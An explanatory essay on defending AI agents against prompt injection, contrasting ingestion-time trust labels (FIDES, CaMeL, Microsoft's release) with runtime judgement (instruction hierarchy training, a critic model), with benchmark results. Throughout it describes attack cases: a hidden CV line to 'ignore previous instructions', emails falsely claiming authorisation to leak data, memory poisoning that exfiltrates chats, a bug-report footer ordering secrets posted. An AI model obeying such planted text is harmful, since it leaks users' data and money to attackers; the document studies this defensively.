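# Trust labels at ingestion and trust judgements at the moment of action in AI agents

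## How outside content reaches an AI agent, and when its trust can be decided

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, which are programs that search the web, open a mailbox, run code, send messages or move money. The model produces only text, and ordinary software turns some of that text into actions and feeds the results back. An agent reads a lot that its user did not write and has not seen, such as emails from strangers, web pages and shared documents. Any of it may be wrong or out of date, and some may come from a person who wants the agent to misbehave.

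Security designers disagree about when to decide how far an agent may rely on outside content. Some decide on arrival, using software that attaches a label to each item and enforces it from then on. Others wait until the agent is about to act, then have a model judge whether the action and the content behind it deserve trust. The timing matters because an item may sit in a searchable archive for months before an agent retrieves it, and people learn and forget a lot in that time.

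### The agent loop

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, sets out the basic cycle. A conversation is a list of messages, each with a role that identifies its source: system for OpenAI, developer for whoever built the application, user for the user, assistant for the model, and tool for the output of a program. After the user makes a request, the model generates a message addressed to a tool, such as a search query for the mailbox. The software runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation as a new message with the tool role, and calls the model again on the longer conversation. The cycle repeats until the model generates a message that ends its turn.

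A model's context is everything it receives at a given step. Tool results stay in the context, so a web page that the agent opened at the second step is usually still there when it writes an email at the ninth. Once untrusted content enters the context, the context is called tainted. The loop runs a harmless lookup and a bank transfer in the same way, although OpenAI warns that some tool calls have effects that are hard to reverse. A tool call that changes something or sends data out is a consequential action, and most of the security argument concerns these actions.

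A company's whole mail archive will not fit into an agent's context, so software prepares it for search in advance. The software cuts each document into passages of perhaps a few hundred words and stores them in an index. It often also stores a numerical representation of each passage's meaning, so that a query can find a passage on the right subject even when the wording differs. A passage returned by such a search is called a retrieved chunk, and it may lack the date or the sender's name unless the software stored those details with it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that the same passage is "evidence" to people who study citation, "context" to people who build retrieval systems and a "taint source" to people who work on security.

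An archived item thus arrives twice, once in the store and once in the context. Both moments count as ingestion.

### One stream of text

The model processes a conversation's list of messages as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Special tags mark where each role begins and ends. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the tag around a tool's output is supposed to mean that the model should take the content into account but never obey it. But the tags are only more tokens in the sequence, and although the model has learned to give them weight, nothing forces it to do so.

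Ye and colleagues measured how much a model relies on role tags when it assigns a role to a piece of text. They trained classifiers on the model's internal activations to detect the assigned role, using identical text under different tags so that the classifiers could learn from the tags alone. In a sample conversation, passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the entire conversation wrapped in user tags. The model was identifying these passages as reasoning by their style.

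Prompt injection is text that somebody places in content an agent reads in order to make the agent follow the writer's instructions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter supplied the CV as data, but the model may treat that line as an instruction. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite a real case, EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability through which a single email made Microsoft Copilot leak files.

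Web developers faced a similar problem decades ago, when attackers typed database commands into web forms and databases executed them. Developers largely solved it with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of a command before user input is added, so the database cannot parse the input as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why this remedy does not carry over to prompt injection. The database language SQL has a grammar that a parser can use to tell code from data. Natural language has no such grammar, and inside a model, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'".

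*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in a model that processes instructions and data in one shared representation without enforced separation. A designer could try to build that separation in, and *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) reports an attempt. The experiment used two small open models, of four and seven billion parameters, each trained in an ordinary version and in a version that kept the system prompt, the user's input and the model's answer in separate streams. Injections succeeded less often against the separated versions on nearly every benchmark, without any security training. Some injections got through, and the result may not hold for larger models. Even so, the single stream looks like a design choice that today's agents have inherited, and anyone securing those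 agents has to work around it.

### Authority and reliability

The word "trust" is used for both authority, meaning whether a text may direct the agent, and reliability, meaning whether what the text says is true. The people who run the system can settle the question of authority by setting a rule, but they can't settle the question of reliability that way.

OpenAI's Model Spec deals mainly with authority. It ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, followed by developers' instructions and then users'. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction delegates some to them. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*), but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

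An item can pass either test and fail the other. If every statement in the candidate's CV is true, the CV is reliable, and the recruiter's agent should use its information about degrees and past jobs. The hidden line still has no authority over who gets an interview. The reverse happens when a user forgets a "not" in a message, an example OpenAI mentions. The user has every right to direct the agent, but the message is wrong, and the agent ought to ask before it does anything with serious consequences.

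Delegation makes this harder. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the agent to follow the security instructions on the company's internal wiki, but an attacker has added instructions to the page to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative rights. The user delegated authority to a location, and the text there then changed. OpenAI wants the agent to stop and query the instructions. A blanket rule against following anything an agent reads would avoid the problem, but few users would accept it, because agents routinely take instructions from tool descriptions and from add-on "skills" that users install. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats this as a key feature of how agents work. According to the paper, the origin of such an instruction is hard to assess, whereas a browser usually loads a script from an explicit web address.

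Attackers exploit the gap between the two questions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It reads like ordinary office mail about a restructuring, with a to-do list. Partway down, it falsely claims that the reader's assistant is fully authorised to retrieve employee profiles, and says the assistant should submit the details to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process. OpenAI concludes that spotting such an attack amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

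A false statement can also cause harm without giving the agent any orders. Wang and colleagues distinguish what influenced an action from what supports it, and note that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a mature solution as one in which a model can read untrusted content for information, but the content cannot change the model's goals, permissions or tool policies. A system that fully achieved this would solve the problem of authority, but it could still pay the wrong person because of a wrong number in the content it read.

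### The supplier's email

Suppose a company has an agent that can search its mail archive and make payments. In March, someone emails from a supplier's address to say that the supplier has changed banks and to give a new account number. The company's software indexes the email with the rest of that day's mail, and nobody acts on it. In June, an employee asks the agent to pay the supplier's latest invoice. The agent searches the archive for the supplier's bank details and retrieves a chunk of the March email.

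The email in the example contains no instruction to the agent. It could have come from the supplier or from a thief with access to the supplier's mailbox.

### Three moments for deciding

**When the item is stored.** In March the company's software has access to the whole email, along with the sender's address, the route the message took, the result of any check on the sending domain and the list of recipients. Recording all this takes little effort in March but may be impossible by June. However, the software has no information about how the email will be used. A wrong account number does little harm in a summary of the year's correspondence but a lot in a bank transfer. The software also can't take account of later events, such as the supplier writing in April to correct the number or reporting in May that someone broke into its mailbox.

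Storing outside content without deciding whether to trust it also carries risk. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack known as SpAIware, in which an untrusted website or document planted malicious instructions in the long-term memory of the ChatGPT app for macOS. The app then sent all of the user's later conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose address contained the user's data. The app had to read the hostile text only once, because the instructions stayed in its memory, which the system presumably treated as a record of the user's own preferences.

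**When the item enters the context** in June, there is a task. Software that fetches the chunk can detect that the employee wants to pay an invoice, that the email is three months old, and that the archive also holds earlier messages with a different account number. Its information about the sender depends on what somebody kept in March. It can't yet examine a proposed action, because the agent might make the payment or might only draft a question to the supplier. This is also the last chance to keep the text away from the model. Afterwards the context is tainted, and the email may influence anything the model writes.

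**When the agent proposes an action**, a check can inspect the tool call and still block it. For a payment, the call includes the payee, account number and amount, and the money has not yet moved. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this the action boundary, the set of interfaces through which an agent reaches or affects protected resources. Under the paper's definition, a prohibited action that a check blocks here is not a security violation.

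At this point, it is difficult to trace the action back to its causes, because a model mixes all its inputs together. The paper lists disentangling them as an open research problem. Wang and colleagues add that a log cannot show directly what shaped the arguments of a tool call. This has to be inferred, for example by removing an item and running the agent again. Some causes are easy to trace, such as when software can match an account number digit for digit with the email from March, but a decision to pay today rather than ask a question first leaves no such trace.

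The agent cannot tell at any of the three moments whether the supplier really changed banks, even by checking the archive. An employee could find out by calling the supplier on a number that did not come from the email.

### Where the two views part

Both approaches check consequential actions before the agent takes them, but they base the check on different information. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a scheme in which the system labels data at ingestion, anything derived from that data inherits the labels, and a fixed policy checks the labels before each tool call. A runtime judge instead assesses the proposed action and the content that led to it when the agent is about to act.

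Much then depends on how accurately a model can tell a genuine change of bank details from a fraudulent one. If it usually can, a rule that treats the two emails alike throws away useful information. If it cannot, it is better to ignore the email's wording, as the rule does. Forgery threatens both designs. A thief who writes from the supplier's real mailbox may get the email a good label when it arrives in March, and a thief who writes persuasively may persuade the model that judges it when the agent acts in June.

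Outdated information is mainly a problem for labels, since a label applied in March reflects only what the company knew then. A judge can use later information if it receives it and someone has recorded where the email came from. Labelling also requires someone to write and maintain the rules, and a strict policy will delay legitimate payments. A judge needs another model call for each action it reviews, and its mistakes also cost money. Either design can refer doubtful cases to a person, but Microsoft warns that routine human approval scales poorly and makes reviewers less vigilant.

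## The case for labelling data when it arrives

A thief who emails the company from the supplier's mailbox chooses every word of the message, and so can influence any check that depends on the wording. Designers who favour labels want the check to depend on facts that the wording can't change, such as where the item came from and who may read it. Software records these facts in the item's trust label, and the policy check before a tool call reads the label instead of the text, so rewording the email doesn't affect the result.

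Supporters of labelling can accept that current models resist obvious injections, as Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. Training a model to ignore injected instructions, or screening its input with a classifier, makes successful attacks rarer but doesn't rule them out. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) cites a 2025 study in which attackers bypassed a combination of two such defences every time and broke twelve others with similar ease.

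An auditor can also check a decision made by a fixed rule, by reading the policy, looking up the label on each item, and working out whether the software should have allowed a given payment. If a model made the decision, the auditor can record its verdict but can't derive it from anything. In the design Microsoft describes, the model decides which actions to attempt and ordinary software decides which to allow. This guarantees that, if the labels and policies are correct, no text in an untrusted item can cause a forbidden tool call, even if it fools the model completely.

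### Label, propagate, check

The technique behind this guarantee is information-flow control, which tracks data through a system and restricts where it can go. Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gave the technique its mathematical form. The Bell-LaPadula model of military secrecy and the Biba model of integrity date from the same decade. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique to language-model agents and introduces a planner called FIDES. A planner is the component that decides at each turn whether to query the model, call a tool or answer the user.

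FIDES first gives each item an integrity label, either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, the set of people who may read it. It can take both labels from metadata. For an email, the readers are the sender and the recipients, and a mail server's check on the sending domain can support trust in the sender's address. Labels can also differ between the fields of one record. In a list of bank transactions, the bank generates the dates and amounts, but a stranger may have typed the description.

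In the published tests, FIDES computed labels when a tool read the data into the context. A tool reads the supplier's email in June, so the email's label can be no better than the metadata the mail archive has kept since March.

The second step is to propagate. When the agent combines items, the result needs a label of its own, and Denning's lattice supplies one. A lattice is a set of labels with an order, written ⊑, that runs from less restrictive to more restrictive. Any two labels have a join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. (A full lattice also has an operation in the opposite direction, which FIDES doesn't need.) For integrity, T ⊑ U, and so

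T ⊔ U = U.

Trusted text mixed with untrusted text is untrusted. For confidentiality, the join is the intersection of the sets of readers. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, then

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

A merged text contains information from both its sources, so only people who may read both may read it. The operation that combines the sources' labels, called the join, gives the same label whatever order the agent combines them in, and that label is never less restrictive than any of the inputs. An attacker therefore can't remove a label by having the agent copy, translate or summarise the text.

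Because a model mixes all its inputs, FIDES conservatively labels the model's output with the join of the labels of everything in the context.

In the third step, software checks each tool call against the policy for that tool. The call has a label ℓ, inherited from the context in which the model chose it, and each argument aᵢ has a label ℓᵢ. The policy sets a ceiling π for the call and πᵢ for each argument. The software allows the call only if ℓ ⊑ π and every ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ. Otherwise it blocks the call or refers it to a person.

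### Trusted action and permitted flow

Two policies cover most tools. Kolluri and colleagues, who include most of the FIDES team, call them "trusted action" and "permitted flow", though the 2025 paper uses slightly different names. Both policies use pairs of labels, with integrity first and readers second. The symbol ⊤ means the most restrictive label, so a ceiling of ⊤ imposes no limit.

**Trusted action** sets the ceiling (T, ⊤) on the call and on each argument that must be trusted. This means that nothing untrusted may have been in the context when the model chose the call, and nothing untrusted may have gone into those arguments. The ⊤ means that data of any confidentiality level is allowed.

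**Permitted flow** applies to a call that sends data *d* to a set of recipients *R*. It sets the ceiling (⊤, *R*) on *d*, where ⊤ allows any level of integrity. If *S* is the set of people who may read *d*, the check is *S* ⊑ *R*. Smaller sets of readers are more restrictive, so this means *R* ⊆ *S*, and every recipient must already have the right to read everything that went into the message.

A tool that changes something, such as a payment tool, must satisfy the trusted action policy. A tool that only sends data out must satisfy either trusted action or a second policy, permitted flow. Trusted action is enough for these tools because users sometimes want to share a confidential document with an outsider. If the context contains nothing untrusted, no attacker can have prompted the request, and the software treats the disclosure as intended. Security researchers call this robust declassification.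 Once the context contains untrusted data, an attacker may have prompted the call, so the data may go only to people already allowed to read it. For especially sensitive tools, a designer can require both policies, as Costa and colleagues did for the tool that adds participants to a calendar event.

### The supplier's email, line by line

Suppose an employee in the accounts team asks the agent to pay the supplier, and the company labels all outside mail untrusted. The supplier and the accounts team may read the March email.

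| What happens | Label of the context | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| The employee asks for the payment | (T, everyone) | No tool call yet |
| The agent searches the mail archive | (T, everyone) | Allowed, because a search changes nothing |
| The March email enters the context | (U, {supplier, accounts team}) | No tool call yet |
| The agent proposes a payment to the new account | (U, {supplier, accounts team}) | Trusted action fails, because U ⋢ T |
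| The agent proposes forwarding the email to an unknown address | (U, {supplier, accounts team}) | Trusted action fails, and so does permitted flow, because the address is not among the readers |
| The agent proposes a reply asking the supplier to confirm | (U, {supplier, accounts team}) | Trusted action fails but permitted flow holds, so the reply may go |

The rule stops the payment whether the email is genuine or fraudulent, so it doesn't help the employee who now has to approve the payment work out which it is. The permitted reply may not help either, since a thief with access to the mailbox can confirm the new number.

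### Keeping untrusted text out of the context

The rule would also block the payment if the agent had ignored the March email and taken the account number from the company's own trusted records, because the email was in the context and might have influenced what the agent chose to pay or when. For the same reason, a newsletter opened at the second step can block a payment at the ninth. Under this rule, a context can only become more restricted as the run goes on.

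One way to soften the rule is to estimate which messages influenced the model's answer and regenerate the answer from those alone, which permits a looser label. FIDES instead tries to keep untrusted text away from the planning model. The idea comes from an April 2023 blog post by the programmer Simon Willison, who called it the Dual LLM pattern. A privileged model plans and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. If that text contains an injected order to send money, the quarantined model can only produce text in response.

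The two models communicate through variables. When a tool returns an email, the software stores the body in its own memory and puts a name such as #email_0.body# in the context. The planning model can then request a tool call that sends #email_0.body# to Anna, and the software substitutes the real text when it makes the call. The context stays trusted, and the stored text keeps its untrusted label. FIDES hides only the parts of a tool result that would make the context's label stricter, so a trusted timestamp stays visible to the model even when the body is hidden.

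Costa and colleagues illustrate the gain with a request to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. An ordinary agent has to read the emails, which taints its context, so sending the message violates trusted action. If a quarantined model writes the summary instead, the agent receives it as a variable and sends it without reading it. A malicious email can still cause the quarantined model to write an empty or false summary, but it cannot change the recipient or add a second message.

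For the supplier's payment, this is not enough. The agent could ask the quarantined model for the account number, receive a variable, and pass it to the payment tool from a clean context. The decision to pay would then be trusted even though the account number was not, and the payment would go through unless someone had set a ceiling on that argument's label. In their tests, Costa and colleagues had the payment tool check only the label of the call, which would let the thief's number through. To prevent this fraud, a company also has to require a trusted account number.

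Some tasks require the planning model to learn something from untrusted text. For example, an agent told to create a calendar event if anyone has requested a meeting must find out whether anyone has. FIDES lets the planning model ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and read the answer. The label records the answer's integrity and its type, with types ordered yes-or-no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text. A policy can then accept an untrusted one-bit answer where it would refuse an untrusted paragraph. One bit is too little to carry instructions, but an attacker could still use it to deceive the agent about, for example, whether a supplier has changed banks.

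### Planning ahead or reading as you go

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, takes the separation further. Before any tool runs, its privileged model writes the whole plan from the user's request, as a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter then executes the program. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the design, the interpreter tracks the sources and permitted readers of every value, and before each tool call it runs a policy function that returns "allow" or "deny".

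CaMeL's planning model never sees tool results, so untrusted text cannot add steps to the program it writes. The text can still influence which path the program takes. If the program branches on whether an invoice exceeds a certain sum, the sender can choose which branch runs, but both branches were already in the program.

FIDES goes back to its planning model after every tool result, and that model can reveal a variable and accept the taint. For example, a user might ask an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. Nobody can write the plan before reading the list, so CaMeL's design cannot handle this request, as Kolluri and colleagues note. FIDES can reveal the list and carry out the harmless tasks on it, but any task that needs a payment or a deletion will fail the trusted action check when the agent attempts it, and will require a person's approval.

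Each approach has practical drawbacks. In CaMeL, the planning model has to write a program that processes tool outputs the model has never seen. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add a full description of the output format to every tool before CaMeL agents completed a reasonable share of tasks. FIDES sends the growing conversation back to its planning model at every step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that, in versions adapted for agents that operate a computer, the extra text processed was 1.88 times an undefended agent's total for CaMeL and 29.6 times for FIDES.

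### Scores on AgentDojo

Researchers have mostly tested these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and other colleagues released in 2024. It simulates four settings: an office workspace, a travel agency, a bank and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 ordinary user tasks and about 35 attacker goals. To test security, researchers pair each user task with the attacker goals in the same setting, plant the injection in data that the agent will read, and count how often the attacker succeeds. To test usefulness, they count the tasks the agent completes with no attack present.

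Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on OpenAI's GPT-4o with a strong attack that exploits knowledge of the agent's tools. The attack produced 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successes with the checks on, but inspection showed that none was real. In one of the Slack cases, for example, the scorer had counted a tool call that the policy had blocked. CaMeL's own results, which *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reprints, show one successful attack in 963 attempts with OpenAI's o4-mini-high and none with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

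The price shows up in the percentage of ordinary tasks completed:

| System and model | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, GPT-4o | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks, GPT-4o | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| FIDES, o1 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |
| CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 1.4 | 52.8 | 48.6 |
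| CaMeL, o4-mini-high | 81.4 | 74.3 | 62.5 | 68.6 |

In the second row, an ordinary agent with labels and checks, but without variables or a quarantined model, also stopped every attack. So the check alone provides the security, and the variables and quarantined model let the agent complete tasks that the check would otherwise block. They work best where the plan doesn't depend on the content of the data. In more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks, the plan depends on that content, often because the user has told the agent to follow the instructions in a file. Those tasks resemble attacks so closely that a rule without access to the meaning of the data has to block many of them.

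Better models have narrowed the gap in task completion between defended and undefended agents, but they haven't closed it. Kolluri and colleagues reran FIDES in early 2026 and counted only tasks completed without human approval. FIDES completed 50.3% with GPT-4o and 57.1% with GPT-5, while undefended agents completed about 72% with either model. The same group also built Prudentia, a planner based on FIDES that considers labels and policies when it plans. It did considerably better than FIDES with GPT-5 but worse with GPT-4o. On a separate industrial benchmark, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that giving each agent in a team its own CaMeL protection lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

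Papers disagree about how useful CaMeL is. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits it with comparable task performance, and the o4-mini-high figures support that. But *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a competing system, tested an adapted copy of CaMeL's released code, which stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Adapting the code could easily have lowered its performance. Still, CaMeL's travel score rose from 1.4% to 74.3% when the model changed, so its published figures are not a reliable guide to its performance in a new setup.

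AgentDojo comes without trust labels, so Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted any field that the benchmark's attacks use, which guaranteed that the labels were correct. The absence of successful attacks is therefore good evidence that the enforcement works with correct labels, but it doesn't show how often a company would label its own data correctly.

The benchmark's attacks are also out of date. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, Peters-Gill and colleagues recorded no successes in 949 attempts against GPT-5.5 with no defence, and a 1.5% success rate against Claude Fable 5. They warn against concluding from these numbers alone that a good model makes labels unnecessary, because adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model covered in large-scale tests.

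A better test is to assume that the attack on the model has already worked. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this for a web-browsing agent by letting the attacker dictate the model's output whenever the model received untrusted content. Its label-based system stopped every attack with all five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and completed between 67% and 86% of ordinary tasks. The completion figures are optimistic because they assume an ideal user who approves every safe request and rejects every unsafe one. SOPGuard, a defence that checks only whether data is moving between websites, let through between 53% and 73% of the attacks. The security result for the label-based system is the closest so far to a direct test of the guarantee, since it doesn't depend on how well any model resists attacks.

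### From research to product

On 20 May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its software library for building agents. It works only in Python so far. Developers attach labels to the data that a tool returns and state which labels each tool that takes actions accepts. The confidentiality label is one of three levels (public, private or user identity) rather than a set of named readers. By default the software hides untrusted results behind variables and logs each call that it blocks or refers to a person. A company can also run the system without enforcement for a while to see how much legitimate work the policies would stop.

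Microsoft demonstrates the system on an agent that sorts bug reports for a public software project. An attacker files a report with a footer claiming that a maintainer has authorised access to the project's secrets. The footer tells the agent to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a comment. If the model obeys, the agent is allowed to open the file, but the contents carry a private label, which makes the whole context private. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the software blocks the comment. An instruction to overwrite a file would also fail, because the developer has set the file-writing tool to refuse any context that contains untrusted text.

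In the May announcement, output from an unlabelled tool was trusted and public by default. According to Microsoft's current documentation, such output is now untrusted by default, so a call is blocked rather than allowed when a developer forgets the integrity label. The default for confidentiality is still public, so the limit on comments does not help a developer who forgets to label a tool that reads private files.

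*APPA* (2026) describes a system that, when a policy blocks a call, works out which approved steps would make the call acceptable. SPIDES extends labels to web pages, where the same page may contain a shop's own text, its customers' reviews and a third party's advertisement. The user lists the websites whose operators they trust, and those operators mark up each part of their pages. Everything from other sites counts as untrusted.

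### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if the labels are right. FIDES infers an email's readers from its addresses, but someone may have forwarded it to other people. In SPIDES, if a user adds a dishonest website to the trusted list, the site's operator can mark hostile text as trusted. And if the company simply trusts all authenticated mail from known suppliers, the thief's email from the real mailbox gets a trusted label and the payment satisfies the trusted action policy.

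The policies also have to be right, as the unchecked account number showed. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who hides instructions in a tool's description, which the agent reads as part of its own configuration.

Labels also have to stay attached to data whenever one agent passes it to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. One agent fetched the records from a database where the experimenters had planted an injection. A coordinating agent had the records summarised and passed the summary to a third agent as part of an instruction. The third agent treated the whole instruction as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address,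 even though every agent had followed its own rules. The fix was to send instructions and data through separate channels and have the interpreter reject any instruction that contains tool output. In the AgentDojo tests, this stopped the few attacks that had still succeeded.

Even with everything in order, the protection covers only direct flows of data. An observer who can see which tools an agent calls may infer something about the private data that led it to call them. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the agent has read something private. Labels also do not correct a model's own mistakes. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a transaction for a large amount and changed the password without reading the untrusted description.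 The policy allowed the change because the agent's context contained no untrusted data.

The largest gap is false statements that lead to no forbidden tool call. One AgentDojo attack aims only to make the agent tell the user that a certain place is gorgeous and worth a visit. FIDES doesn't stop it, because its policies apply to tool calls and not to answers. The thief could exploit the same gap. Suppose the employee asks the agent only for the supplier's current account number. The agent reports the number in the March email, and the employee types it into the bank's website. No policy check runs. The software still has the email's untrusted label and could display it beside the answer, which might be enough to prompt the employee to check by phone.

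## The case for judging trust when the agent acts

The company's software could not predict in March whether the supplier's email would be used in a summary or a payment. The email is reliable enough for a summary but not for a payment, so designers who favour a runtime judge conclude that nobody can decide how far to trust an item before knowing how it will be used.

FIDES's policies differ by tool, but the right action can depend on the user's request even when the email and the tool stay the same. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of a colleague who writes that a supplier agreement is ready for sign-off and that the user's email assistant may acknowledge receipt. The assistant should reply if the user has asked it to confirm receipt of finalised contracts, but not if the user is heading into meetings and has asked only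 for a summary. With only that email in the context, FIDES would allow the reply in both cases, because the sender is already among the permitted readers.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of such emails. One email in each pair contained a claim that someone had already authorised the assistant to act, and the other contained a neutral request. They ran two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection classifier, on the emails alone. The versions scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The emails contained none of the stock phrases, such as "ignore all instructions", that these classifiers learn to detect, so a classifier trained for the purpose might well do better. But even that classifier could not determine whether the user wanted a reply, because that depends on the user's request, which it never receives.

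The argument draws on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that whether it is proper to pass on information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it moves. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five factors to an agent's actions. In one of their examples, an email asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. Whether the refund is proper depends on whether the head really approved it. A design that cuts the agent's decisions off from outside content will refuse the refund even when the claim is true.

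Some relevant information also accumulates after an item arrives. In another of their experiments, a user let an agent handle one kind of request from a colleague, and the colleague later asked for something outside that permission. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 29.9% of the time with no record of earlier requests, and 7.0% with a history of legitimate ones. The history helped GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro less, and both still complied about a quarter of the time.

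### Training the agent to rank its sources

The agent itself can judge trust. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by source, with the system message first, the user second and tool outputs last. A model trained this way has to apply the ranking while reading everything in its context, including any hostile text.

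Wallace and colleagues trained the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones and to ignore those that do not. If a developer has set up a bot to sell cars, the bot should obey a customer who asks it to speak Spanish and ignore one who tells it to sell a car for $1. To teach the model to follow instructions that fit, they split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. To teach it to ignore the others, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen them. Resistance to theft of the system message improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, improved by more than 30%, although the training data contained none. The model also refused some harmless requests.

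Wallace and colleagues did not attempt this distinction for web pages and tool outputs. They assumed that the model should ignore any instruction there. Taken literally, that is the blanket rule that few users would accept.

OpenAI's later work states a more permissive rule. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the ranking in OpenAI's Model Spec as a formula, with tool outputs in last place. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th source, counting from the top. Then

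Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Each source can narrow the options left open by the sources above it, but cannot overrule them. The formula only settles conflicts. If an email asks the agent to copy a receipt to a second address and the user has said nothing about copies, there is no conflict, so the formula does not rule out the instruction.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on conversations in which a high-ranked message sets a rule that a short program can check, such as never revealing a PIN. An attacking model wrote the lower-ranked message, tried it on the current version of the trained model, and revised it. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Robustness rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections, but only from 88% to 91% on the public benchmark CyberSecEval 2. Paid testers who could keep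 revising their attacks succeeded in 11.7% of their assignments, down from 36.2% before the training. Their success rate fell further, to 7.1%, when a second copy of the model checked each response.

Four ranks may be too few for an agent that reads group chats, add-on skills and files from several departments. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, tagged instructions with up to 12 levels of privilege and told models which level should win. The conflicts involved no deception, yet the best models passed fewer than half of the 853 tasks, under a strict standard in which one missed instruction failed the whole task. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each lost more than eight points when only the format of the tags changed. The tags are in effect trust labels that the model has to enforce, and software would have enforced them without error. *Training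 LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on five levels and treats the ranking as a lattice, like the labels in FIDES. Neither five-level nor three-level training was consistently better.

None of this training helps much with the supplier's email, because the email contains no instructions that the agent could rank. A model that follows the hierarchy perfectly may still read the new account number as information and use it.

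### A second model that reviews the action

Another approach is to have a dedicated model make the decision. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes how Google does this for the Gemini agent in its browser. After the agent plans a step, a separate Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, decides whether the step serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives metadata about the proposed action but no unfiltered web content. If it vetoes the step, it gives the agent feedback and the agent plans again. Parker gives no error rates for the critic.

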